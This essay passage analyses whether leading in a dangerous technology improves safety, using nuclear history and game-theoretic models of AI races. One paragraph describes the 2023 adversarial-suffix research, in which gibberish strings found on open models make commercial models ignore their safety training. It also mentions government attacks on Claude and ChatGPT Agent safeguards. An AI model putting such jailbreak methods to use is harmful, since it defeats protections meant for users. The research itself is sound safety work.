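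This is good evidence that a country can lose its access by falling behind, since Congress wrote the condition into law. But Britain never led. It tested its atomic bomb seven years after the Americans and its hydrogen bomb five years after them, and was still close enough to get access. France tested an atomic bomb in 1960 but got no comparable agreement, so trust must have mattered too.

The bomb brought Britain only some of the respect Bevin had hoped for. In 1956, four years after Britain got the bomb, American financial pressure forced it to withdraw its troops from Egypt. After 1958 it adopted an American warhead design, which was much cheaper than its own, and soon depended on American missiles as well. The best evidence that the bomb gave Britain influence over safety came in 1963, when it joined the United States and the Soviet Union in negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere,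 which Macmillan had pressed for. Countries without nuclear weapons had campaigned for such a ban since 1954, but they did not take part in the final talks.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Countries without the bomb had more success in limiting its spread. Ireland had no prospect of building one, but in 1958 its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began proposing that nuclear powers stop giving nuclear weapons to other countries and that those countries promise not to acquire them. The UN General Assembly adopted his idea unanimously in 1961, and it became the basis of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968.

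The two superpowers wrote the first drafts of the treaty. By the end of 1966 they had agreed to ban transfers of nuclear weapons to countries that did not have them. Many of those countries, including American and Soviet allies, objected to a permanent division between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of the objectors could build a bomb within ten years, and the treaty would have been much less effective without them.

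*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes what those countries got. From the second half of 1967, Washington and Moscow revised the draft treaty. Countries that gave up the bomb would accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but the inspections were not to hamper their economic development. All members would also facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses. The IAEA now teaches newcomers to nuclear power how to prevent accidents and protect fuel from theft, which reduces the risk to their neighbours.

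In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a great increase in the number of nuclear-armed states within a decade. Today there are nine, although about 40 countries could build the bomb. This is partly because the United States promised to defend its allies. It is less clear that the exchange of technology helped. Several studies found that countries receiving civilian nuclear aid were more likely to seek weapons, though one of them also found that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a weapons programme less likely. The historian Dane Swango rejects the idea that the United States was trading aid for restraint, but he writes that countries without weapons refused to join the treaty unless they received something in exchange.

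They also tried to get the nuclear powers to disarm, and largely failed. The treaty obliges its members to negotiate on disarmament but sets no date. The superpowers kept adding warheads for most of the next two decades, then cut their arsenals through agreements with each other. The followers could obtain reactors and training, which the leaders could provide with fairly little sacrifice, but had no way to make the leaders give up weapons.

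So the treaty is a counterexample to the claim that only a leader can make a dangerous technology safer. It is less clear how far behind a country can be and still have influence. Ireland supplied the idea, but the superpowers made concessions mainly to win over countries that could build a bomb.

### Helping rivals to be safe

A follower may also get safety methods from the leader without catching up. Leaders have a selfish reason to share them, because a rival's unauthorised launch could kill their own people. In 1962 the United States decided to fit some of its bombs with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code. Later that year a Pentagon official described the idea in public, partly so that the Soviets would copy it.

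Jeffrey Ding compared this case with later ones in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He argues that sharing a safety method depends on its complexity as well as on politics. The Soviets needed little more than the idea of a lock. More advanced systems depend on know-how that engineers pass on by working together, and it is hard to teach someone to fit a lock deep inside a warhead without discussing how the warhead works. American and Russian laboratories managed to share such know-how in the 1990s, after their scientists had built trust through joint work on verifying limits on nuclear tests.

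The United States refused to share its advanced locks for nuclear weapons with China in the 1990s and with Pakistan after 2001. From 1994, American and Chinese weapons laboratories did work together on protecting nuclear material, but this ended in 1999 after a congressional committee accused China of stealing warhead designs. The United States gave Pakistan about $100 million worth of fences, detectors and training. Pakistani officials also worried that an American lock might contain a hidden off switch.

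In each case the country with the better method decided what to share, so these examples support having a careful leader somewhere, but not the view that everyone else must catch up to be safe. If Ding is right, a company could easily give its rivals a test for deceptive behaviour, because a description and some code would be enough. Sharing a way of training models to be honest would be much harder to do without also teaching rivals how to train better models.

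### Markets and chips

Countries behind in AI have some leverage that countries without the bomb did not, because AI companies want customers everywhere and depend on hardware that comes from only a few places.

The European Union has no company at the frontier, but it is a market of about 450 million people. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test for severe risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to comply. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the accompanying code of practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused to sign.

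Even a single national regulator can have some effect. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. Within a month OpenAI had added an age check and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training, and the service returned.

But a company can also choose not to offer its products in Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU its new models that work with images, blaming unpredictable regulation. The AI Act also does not cover military uses. Europeans worry about the drawbacks of strict rules, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing.

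The Netherlands and Taiwan have more direct power over the frontier. The Dutch company ASML alone sells the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. The Dutch government has kept the machines out of China since 2019, which is a large part of why China cannot mass-produce chips as good as Nvidia's. When investigators found in 2024 that chips TSMC had made for another customer had ended up in a Huawei AI processor, TSMC stopped supplying that customer.

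Both governments have mainly used this power as Washington wished. ASML's machines contain American parts, which lets the United States legally restrict where they are exported, and Taiwan relies on American protection. Neither government has made an American company accept safety tests in exchange for chips. Cutting off supplies also encourages the other side to replace them, as the Soviets did with uranium. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, though it had not yet produced working chips.

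China has its own chokepoint and has used it against the leader. At the end of September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Ten days later, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals needed to make electronics and weapons. After Trump and Xi Jinping met on 30 October, both governments suspended their measures for a year. China was several months behind in AI, but it changed American policy within weeks. It was protecting its trade, but a government could use the same method for safety.

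### Testing and research from outside

Evaluators influence companies by finding out what the companies need to know. METR helped devise the first frontier safety policy. Britain's AI Security Institute started in 2023 with about £100 million. The four biggest American spenders on AI now spend that much in less than two hours. In 2025 the institute's staff sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on the web. Attacks that the institute and its American counterpart devised against Claude led Anthropic to rebuild part of its defences.

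The companies decide how much outsiders see. METR had about three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 model before its release in April 2025, and it warned that such short testing could miss dangerous abilities. Neither METR nor the British institute can stop a release. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies would let them see more, but their access would still depend on the companies' consent.

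Researchers can study open-weight models without anyone's permission. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, used small open models to find strings of apparent gibberish that make a model ignore its safety training. The strings also worked on commercial models whose internals the researchers could not inspect, succeeding about two thirds of the time against Google's PaLM 2 but only about 2% of the time against Claude 2. The companies thus learned of a weakness in their products from people with far less computing power.

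Others have worked on making open models safer, which matters because removing a model's refusals costs so little. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), removed texts useful for making biological weapons before training a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The model never learned the material and still performed poorly on the subject after 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach it. Its other abilities hardly suffered. But the model could use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, and it was far smaller than frontier models.

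These results weaken the research case for leading. Anthropic argues that the most serious problems may appear only in the most capable systems. If so, outsiders would learn of them late. How late depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the leading ones, which was about three months in early December 2026. Three months is a long time if a new model is about to cause a disaster, but it matters much less for research that takes years. Cost is a bigger obstacle for most universities, since even running the best open-weight models takes a rack of expensive chips, and retraining them takes many more.

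### Diplomacy

Britain and South Korea used summits to press companies to publish safety policies. The Chinese developer Z.ai, then called Zhipu, made the same promise in Seoul as the American companies, but METR does not list it among the companies that have kept that promise. The hosts had no way to punish a company that did nothing.

Spain and Costa Rica led the talks that produced a United Nations scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The United States rejected the idea of international bodies governing AI, and it voted against appointing the panel's 40 members in February 2026. The General Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2. The panel can tell governments what scientists know about the risks, but it has no authority over any developer.

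China has used diplomacy both to gain influence and to reduce risk. More than 140 countries co-sponsored its 2024 UN resolution on helping poorer countries benefit from AI. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest safety agreement so far between the leader and its closest follower. But it was easy to make, because neither government had announced plans to do otherwise, and it includes no way of checking that either side complies.

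Kumari argues that countries without advanced models, chips or computing power may have to live with systems shaped by decisions they did not make. This is probably true of the pace of frontier development, which no middle power has yet changed, but it is less true of how people use AI. She reports that DoorDash, Airbnb and Siemens have been experimenting with Chinese models, which gives Chinese developers some influence over Western businesses even though they are in second place.

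### Trading restraint for knowledge

A follower's willingness to stop is also valuable to the leader. *The IAEA Solution* models the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example of a more general bargain, in which a follower gives up a dangerous line of work and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

In Stafford and Trager's model, two countries each have a stock of AI discoveries, and the leader is *G* discoveries ahead. Each round, a country can do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. In their main worked example, research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery, and each new discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being "transformative AI", which ends the race. The winner then gains 1 per round and the loser loses 4 per round, forever. Research can also cause accidents, which lower both countries' payoffs by an average of 0.25 per round for each country doing research.

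Ordinary discoveries are valuable too. A discovery is worth 0.9 per round to the leader if only the leader has it, and 0.45 per round to each side if both have it. Under the bargain, the follower does no research, and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays at *G*. If either side cheats, both go back to racing permanently.

Whether they accept depends on what would happen in a race, and the example's inputs are enough to work this out. In any round the leader has a 4% chance of winning outright. The gap widens by one with probability 0.216, narrows by one with probability 0.24, and otherwise stays the same. If *p*(*G*) is the follower's chance of winning from *G* discoveries behind, then

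*p*(*G*) = 0.504 *p*(*G*) + 0.216 *p*(*G* + 1) + 0.24 *p*(*G* − 1).

Two countries that are level each have an even chance, so *p*(0) = ½, and the solution is *p*(*G*) ≈ ½ × 0.693^*G*.

| Gap | Follower's chance of winning a race | Follower | Leader | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | Refuses | Accepts | Race |
| 2 | 24% | Accepts | Accepts | Bargain |
| 3 | 17% | Accepts | Refuses | Race |

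Only when the gap is two discoveries will the leader share what it has found and the follower give up its chance of winning. A follower one discovery behind has too good a chance to give up, and a leader three or more ahead is so likely to win anyway that it prefers to keep its discoveries to itself.

The bargain also depends on the stakes. If the penalty for losing is 1 per round instead of 4, the follower would accept the bargain at any gap, but the leader would refuse at every gap because it has less to fear from a race. When ordinary discoveries are worth much less, a follower that is far enough behind gives up without a bargain. The numbers are illustrative, and other values allow a bargain at a wider range of gaps. But they undermine the assumption that a bigger lead always makes a race less likely.

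Sharing knowledge can persuade a follower to stop racing when paying it would not. If the leader paid the follower to stop, the gap would grow until the follower could no longer threaten to race, and the payments would end. A follower that foresaw this would not stop. Shared discoveries keep the follower close enough to resume racing if the leader cheats. The deal can hold even when one side can't see what the other is doing. A follower may decide against secret research if transformative AI is probably far off or accidents would be very harmful. If the follower can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share something on a fixed schedule, though a long run of bad luck in its research might then look like cheating.

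Britain and the United States came close to a bargain like this in 1949, but it failed partly because of national pride and espionage, which the model leaves out. The Americans offered to set aside atomic bombs for British use if Britain cut back its own programme, which would have given Britain access to the weapon well before 1952. Britain refused to depend on others for something so important and proposed instead to limit its programme in exchange for American bombs of its own. Several American officials objected, and the arrest of the spy Klaus Fuchs in February 1950 ended the talks.

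The model measures the gap in discoveries, but the available measurements are in months, so we can't easily tell whether the bargain would hold between the United States and China. China would also have to accept that America would reach transformative AI first, which its leaders would find much harder than giving up a weapon that others already had. Inspectors can tell a power reactor from a bomb factory, but the same advance in training may improve both a model's medical advice and its hacking.

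Distillation is also a problem because a follower that can copy much of what the leader knows has little reason to promise anything in return. If the barriers that Anthropic and OpenAI put up in the autumn of 2026 keep working, the United States will have more to offer China in exchange for restraint.

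## Working out whether racing reduces safety: the formal models

The bargain over discoveries is one of several mathematical models of competition for a dangerous technology. To build one, a researcher decides who the players are, what each can choose and what each gains from every outcome, then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Such a model can show which assumptions a conclusion needs, though not how dangerous AI is. This is useful because both supporters and critics of leading in AI tend to treat their conclusions as obvious.

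### How much safety a lead buys

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that many later ones extend. Teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

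A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team loses when a rival wins safely. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. The paper states the result without the steps, but they are short. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *D* to the follower, because that is the chance that its AI will work. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

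*s* − *D* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1. With *D* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, its safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

| Lead (*D*) | Disaster, *e* = 0.25 | Disaster, *e* = 0.5 | Disaster, *e* = 1 |
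|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The model measures a lead by how much safety the follower would have to give up to draw level. At a lead of 0.2, a follower as careful as the leader would have to give up a fifth of full safety. Nobody knows what America's lead of about six months would be on this scale.

Supporters of leading can point out that, in this model, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 with enmity at 0.5 doubles the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8. Critics can answer that halving enmity has the same effect, and that trying to pull ahead doesn't widen the lead if the follower speeds up just as much. The model leaves out the critics' main complaint, that racing makes dangerous technology arrive sooner, because it fixes each team's capability in advance.

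The formula also leaves out good intentions. It assumes both teams have the same preferences, so a team with a given lead takes the same risk whichever team it is. The result is a reason to want some team to be well ahead. To argue that this team should be the United States, or Anthropic, one must also claim that it minds a disaster more than its rivals do.

Competitors could also reduce enmity by sharing the winnings. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added to the model a promise by every company to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. If the winner gives half to causes that all the companies value as much as their own profits, enmity falls by half. A leader with *D* = 0.2 and *e* = 1 then raises its safety from 0.2 to 0.4. If the companies care less about the causes, and regard a donation as 40% as bad as a disaster, safety rises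 only to 0.32. However, a company that had won such a race might be too powerful for anyone to hold it to its promise, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge.

### More competitors and better information

Armstrong and his co-authors also asked what happens with more teams, and when teams know less about one another. In this version each team draws its capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. A high *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners. With *μ* = 2 and enmity at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

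| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous because the leader is likely to have a closer rival. But they can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability, because weak teams take the biggest risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With *μ* = 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%.

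Teams are safest when they don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. This finding is a problem for anyone who wants better measurements of the gap between the United States and China, but it depends on the unrealistic assumption that the team with the highest score always wins.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. Two states compete, and each has a performance *k*, equal to its capability minus its safety. State 1 wins with probability

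e^(*mk*₁) ÷ (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is how decisive the race is. If two states are level and one cuts its safety by 0.2, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% when *m* is 1. When *m* is 5 it rises to 73%, and when *m* is 20 to 98%. Decisive races are more dangerous because the same sacrifice of safety buys a much better chance of winning.

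Information about a rival has two opposing effects in this model. States that learn they are far apart in capability become more careful, because cutting corners gains them little, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with high enmity, the second effect is stronger only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, the race is safer when both sides' capabilities are public than when each side knows only its own.

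In a less decisive race, a leader that can see a close rival gains little from a slight edge, so both states quickly become more careful. When each state knows only its own capability, most of the danger comes from weak states taking risks to catch up, and they have less reason to become more careful.

How decisive the AI race is is a matter of judgement. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as researchers learn what works, and scaling laws have made AI progress fairly predictable. But followers can copy so much that a small lead may not decide the race. David Sacks's view that every month counts describes a decisive race, and Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" describes high enmity. If both men are right, the United States and China are in the kind of race that produces the most corner-cutting in this model.

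The paper applies its argument about information to the missile gap, which a credible Soviet disclosure might have ended sooner. But the gap is a weak example of lost safety, because the Americans responded mainly by building more missiles rather than building them less carefully.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This matters for AI because a company in third place also trains and runs dangerous models. In Armstrong's example with *D* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, the follower's safety level is 0.2, half the leader's, but this does no harm because the follower loses. The race becomes more dangerous once the loser's tests can also go wrong, because the loser is usually less careful and each side benefits less from its own precautions.

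### When a follower gambles

Armstrong's formula implies that a bigger lead always makes the leader safer. It does not account for a follower that deploys an unready system because it expects to lose otherwise. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe studied this possibility in a preliminary working paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022).

Two states start at different levels of knowledge. In each round, each state has a chance of reaching the next level and decides whether to deploy the technology or wait. A state can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, which is risky, or a weaker version that it understands better. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology is completely safe. The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −*e*, and a disaster gives both states −1.

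A simplified case shows when the follower gambles. Suppose it is certain to lose if it waits, and deploying now gives it a probability *w* of winning and a probability *d* of causing a disaster. If neither happens, it loses as before. Deploying gains the follower *e* with probability *w* and costs it an extra 1 − *e* with probability *d*, so it gambles if

*e* > *d* ÷ (*w* + *d*).

With a 30% chance of winning and a 10% chance of disaster, the follower gambles whenever enmity is above 0.25. If its chance of winning is only 5%, it gambles only when enmity is above 0.67. The most dangerous follower is therefore hostile and far enough behind to be desperate, but still capable enough to have a chance of winning.

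If such a follower catches up, the shared risk can fall, because the follower can now deploy the same version of the technology with a better understanding of it. In one of the paper's examples, this cuts the risk of disaster from 11% to 1% per attempt. When enmity is moderate, or the follower is too weak to win by gambling, catching up raises the risk, because a follower that was waiting now has a reason to compete. If enmity is low enough, neither state deploys the technology until it is safe.

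This is a serious problem for a policy of keeping China a few months behind. American chip controls slow Chinese companies without putting them out of the race, which could leave China in the most dangerous position if enmity is high. The result depends on the assumption that a follower can win with inferior technology, however advanced the leader's is. That is plausible for a surprise attack with a new weapon, but less so if the leader's better AI could block the attack.

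Stafford and colleagues warn against using their result to justify helping either side. They would rather reduce enmity, which never increases the risk of disaster in their model. Improving safety can increase it. In one example with fairly low enmity, neither side uses the most capable version of its technology if doing so carries a risk of disaster above about 20%, but both always use it if that risk is below about 17%. A safety advance that lowered the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. So they suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share a small safety improvement until they can make the technology much safer.

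### Whether a worse disaster makes anyone more careful

Two recent papers seem to disagree about whether fear of a catastrophe can stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that it can't, because a catastrophe would harm every player equally. The harm therefore cancels out when a player compares waiting with deploying, and everyone races however large it is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that a pause can be in a state's own interest if the state considers losing control of AI much worse than losing the race.

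A small example shows how both can be right. It uses the assumption of Roussel and colleagues that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Two states are level, and a state that races always beats one that pauses. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0 and a catastrophe costs each state *C*. One state's payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.5 | −0.15*C* |
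| It races | 0.85 − 0.15*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

If the rival races, racing is better by 0.425 whatever *C* is, because the danger exists either way. If the rival pauses, pausing is better once *C* exceeds about 2.3. The prospect of a severe enough catastrophe can therefore keep two states from racing, but only if each trusts the other to pause. Someone who says that powerful AI is coming regardless is considering only the case where the rival races, shown in the right-hand column.

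Even in that column, *C* cancels out only because the example has a single winner whose AI might fail. If each racing state could cause a separate catastrophe, joining the race would add to the danger and *C* would matter again.

Roussel and colleagues also describe what can happen when one state is well ahead. The leader may pause because it expects to win anyway and fears a catastrophe. The follower races because the leader's caution gives it a chance to overtake. Supporters of the buffer argument worry about this situation, and a leader that foresees it may decide not to pause.

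### A leader that lets its rival catch up

The formal models so far assume a race with a finishing line. Companies selling AI don't obviously have one, since they can keep earning money from their AI whether they are first or second. Fudenberg and Koh published a model of this kind of competition, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, in September 2026, soon after Amodei called for pacing.

Two companies choose how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. While the more capable company is above the threshold, a disaster could end both companies' profits, and the risk can grow as that company gets further above it. Each company's profit grows with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*.

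In what Fudenberg and Koh call the pacing equilibrium, a leader at the threshold slows to the rate at which safety advances, while the follower keeps racing. Once the follower catches up with the leader, it slows to the same rate. A leader already above the threshold may pause completely until safety catches up.

Whether pacing lasts depends on the effective hazard, a single number for the danger of racing on from the threshold. Two limits divide its possible values into three ranges. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5 they are:

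| Effective hazard | In the example | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the limits | 0.5 to 1 | Either |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 1 | Pacing, but not constant racing by both |

The limits reflect how much profit growth companies give up by slowing down. Two companies that pace together give up profit growth at a rate of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), so pacing is worthwhile for both only if the hazard is greater than that. A company that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − *g*)*α*, because its rival keeps advancing. Above the upper limit, the hazard is high enough that a leader will slow down even if its rival never does.

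In the middle range, a company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. At a hazard of 0.9, for example, pacing forever is worth 0.400 to two level companies at the threshold and racing forever is worth 0.345, in units of their present profit, so both would rather pace. But if a company is slightly ahead of a rival that will never slow down, slowing until the rival catches up and then racing again is worth only 0.340, less than racing from the start.

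Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier, because companies give up less growth by matching it. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2. But if the frontier is too far above the threshold, the leader would lose so much by waiting that it prefers to keep racing. Companies that intend to pace therefore have a reason to start early.

Here the leader deliberately gives up its lead, and the follower stops racing once it catches up because it faces the same danger. In the buffer argument, by contrast, a leader can slow down only until its rival catches up. The follower's decision to stop depends largely on the absence of a final prize. If the first company to reach some level of capability gained lasting control, as Bessent fears China would, a follower that had caught up would have a strong reason to keep racing.

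Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Suppose rivals see a model only when its owner deploys it, after a fixed delay. Pacing fails whatever the delay if the hazard is in the low range, and can survive any delay if the hazard is in the high range. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is short, because a longer delay gives a company that secretly speeds up time to build a lead before its rival responds.

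With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, secretly speeding up is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once. The value rises the longer the rival takes to notice, and at a delay of about 0.61 it reaches 0.400, the value of pacing. Pacing fails if the delay is any longer. The unit of time is arbitrary (it is how long a racing company takes to gain one unit of capability), so 0.61 does not convert into months. But real delays can be substantial. Anthropic, for example, had its Mythos-class models to itself for two months. Evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay if they told rivals what they saw.

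*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, shows that more transparency is not always better. Its model assumes that a company that stops can never start again. If news of a stop travels slowly, both companies may race until disaster is certain, because neither expects the other to respond in time. Faster news solves that problem but gives each company a reason to wait for the other to stop first. When the companies only partly trust each other, more transparency can therefore make an early stop impossible, and increasing it further can make an early stop possible again.

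### How much slower a common rule would be

In November 2026 the economist Li Gan published *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which quantifies the harm from competition. It models three companies during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company devotes 5% of its compute to safety, chooses how much to devote to making models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers.

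A company wants to finish the takeoff early because it prefers to get its money sooner and because an earlier finish improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. A year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. But a catastrophe at any one of the three companies destroys the value of all of them.

When a company speeds up, it adds danger for everyone but considers only the third of that danger that threatens its own value. Gan calls this the hazard externality. Similarly, a factory whose smoke spreads over a whole town has too little reason to install a filter.

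Gan works out how much safer a month's delay has to make the takeoff before a company will accept it. He measures this as a reduction in cumulative hazard, which is close to a reduction in probability when the numbers are small. If one rule binds all three companies, another month is worth accepting when it removes at least 0.25%, the monthly rate at which they discount future money. For *N* racing companies the requirement is

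*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *r* is the discount rate, *κ* measures how much a head start helps and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 7.5% and *π* = 0.5, this comes to 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. A racing company therefore turns down delays that the three would gladly accept together, unless they are 33 times as useful as a common rule would require. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 points of the total, and the hazard externality for only half a point.

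| Situation | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three companies, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies, no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Three companies, common rule | 69 months | 6% |

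The common rule in the last row is close to a halt, because companies would cut the share of their compute spent on making models more capable from 50% to 0.06%. The version limited to a year's delay is closer to what people usually mean by pacing, and it leaves the risk at 47%.

In this model, raising the share of compute used for safety from 5% to 25% lowers the risk to 4.1% if a common rule limits companies' speed. Without a speed limit, the same increase lowers the risk only to 54%, partly because safer companies race faster. For the same reason, the voluntary safety accord that six companies signed at the White House in September would not slow the race in the model.

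A company that slows down alone reduces the risk of catastrophe by about a quarter as much as the common rule does, though the reduction is still large. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut the share of compute they spend on capabilities only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Gan's figures imply that the chance would have been about 61% if the rivals had not slowed at all, so roughly 14 of the 18 points come from the careful company's own models being less dangerous, and only four from its influence on its rivals.

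### What Gan's numbers depend on

The inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their compute on capabilities. The model therefore shows how much a common rule might help if racing led to a 75% chance of catastrophe, but it does not show that racing is that dangerous.

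The most important assumption is that safety knowledge builds up over time, at a rate that doesn't depend on how capable the models are. Each month of delay then makes every later model safer. Without this learning, slowing down only means spending longer with dangerous systems, and neither racing companies nor anyone setting a common rule for them would choose it. But if safety researchers need very capable models to learn much, as Anthropic argues, they would learn less from delay early in the takeoff than Gan assumes, and 69 months would be too long.

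Gan also reports that the result fails if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. Companies then don't settle on spending half their compute on capabilities, whatever the strength of the contest. A short takeoff concentrates the danger in fewer months, so getting through it quickly avoids more exposure. If the contest keeps its original strength, companies race even faster, and the common rule is still far safer. With a 12-month takeoff, the chance of catastrophe is 79% when companies race and about 8% under the rule.

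The calibration also fails if a full-speed takeoff carries less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe, because companies would then go faster than Gan assumes even with no prize for speed. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates below that, at 5–10%, although Gan points out that a full-speed takeoff should be riskier than AI in general. If the chance is 25%, a common rule still lowers it to about 4%, but a racing company's requirement for accepting delay falls from 33 times the common rule's requirement to seven times. The hazard externality then explains more of the extra risk than the contest does, averaged over the two orders in which the two causes can be removed.

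In Gan's model, if every company published its discoveries immediately, they would all slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without the rule. Each company's research would advance all of them together, so none could get ahead by moving faster. Drafting already has a little of this effect, because a leader gains less from a discovery that others will soon copy. But real companies publish late and keep some discoveries secret. Foreign rivals would also learn from whatever they published.

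Gan leaves out foreign rivals, which limits what we can infer from the model about China. A Chinese company outside an American rule would keep adding danger, much as the two unrestrained rivals do when one company slows down. If the Chinese company were far behind, the rule would still give American companies most of the extra time. If it were close, they would be in the same position as the company that slows down alone.

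## Looking for evidence that racing reduces safety

Most of the formal models predict that close competitors will cut corners on safety, and many specialists expect the same. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks of AI. Competition between developers tied for first in severity. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths, within five years. But these ratings are opinions, and they were probably influenced in part by the same theory.

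The effect of racing on safety is hard to observe because accidents during a race may have other causes, such as carelessness or a danger that nobody yet understood. To attribute an accident to racing, one has to show that the same people would have taken more care without competitors.

### The Windscale fire

Britain built two reactors at Windscale to make plutonium for its first atomic bombs. Each was a huge stack of graphite with uranium fuel in channels, and fans blew air through the channels to carry off the heat. By the mid-1950s the government also wanted tritium, a form of hydrogen used in hydrogen bombs, and it was in a hurry because it hoped to test such a bomb before an international agreement stopped testing. The reactors had not been designed to make tritium. Engineers trimmed the metal fins that helped to cool the fuel cans, because the fins absorbed neutrons, and loaded cartridges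 of lithium and magnesium, which burn easily.

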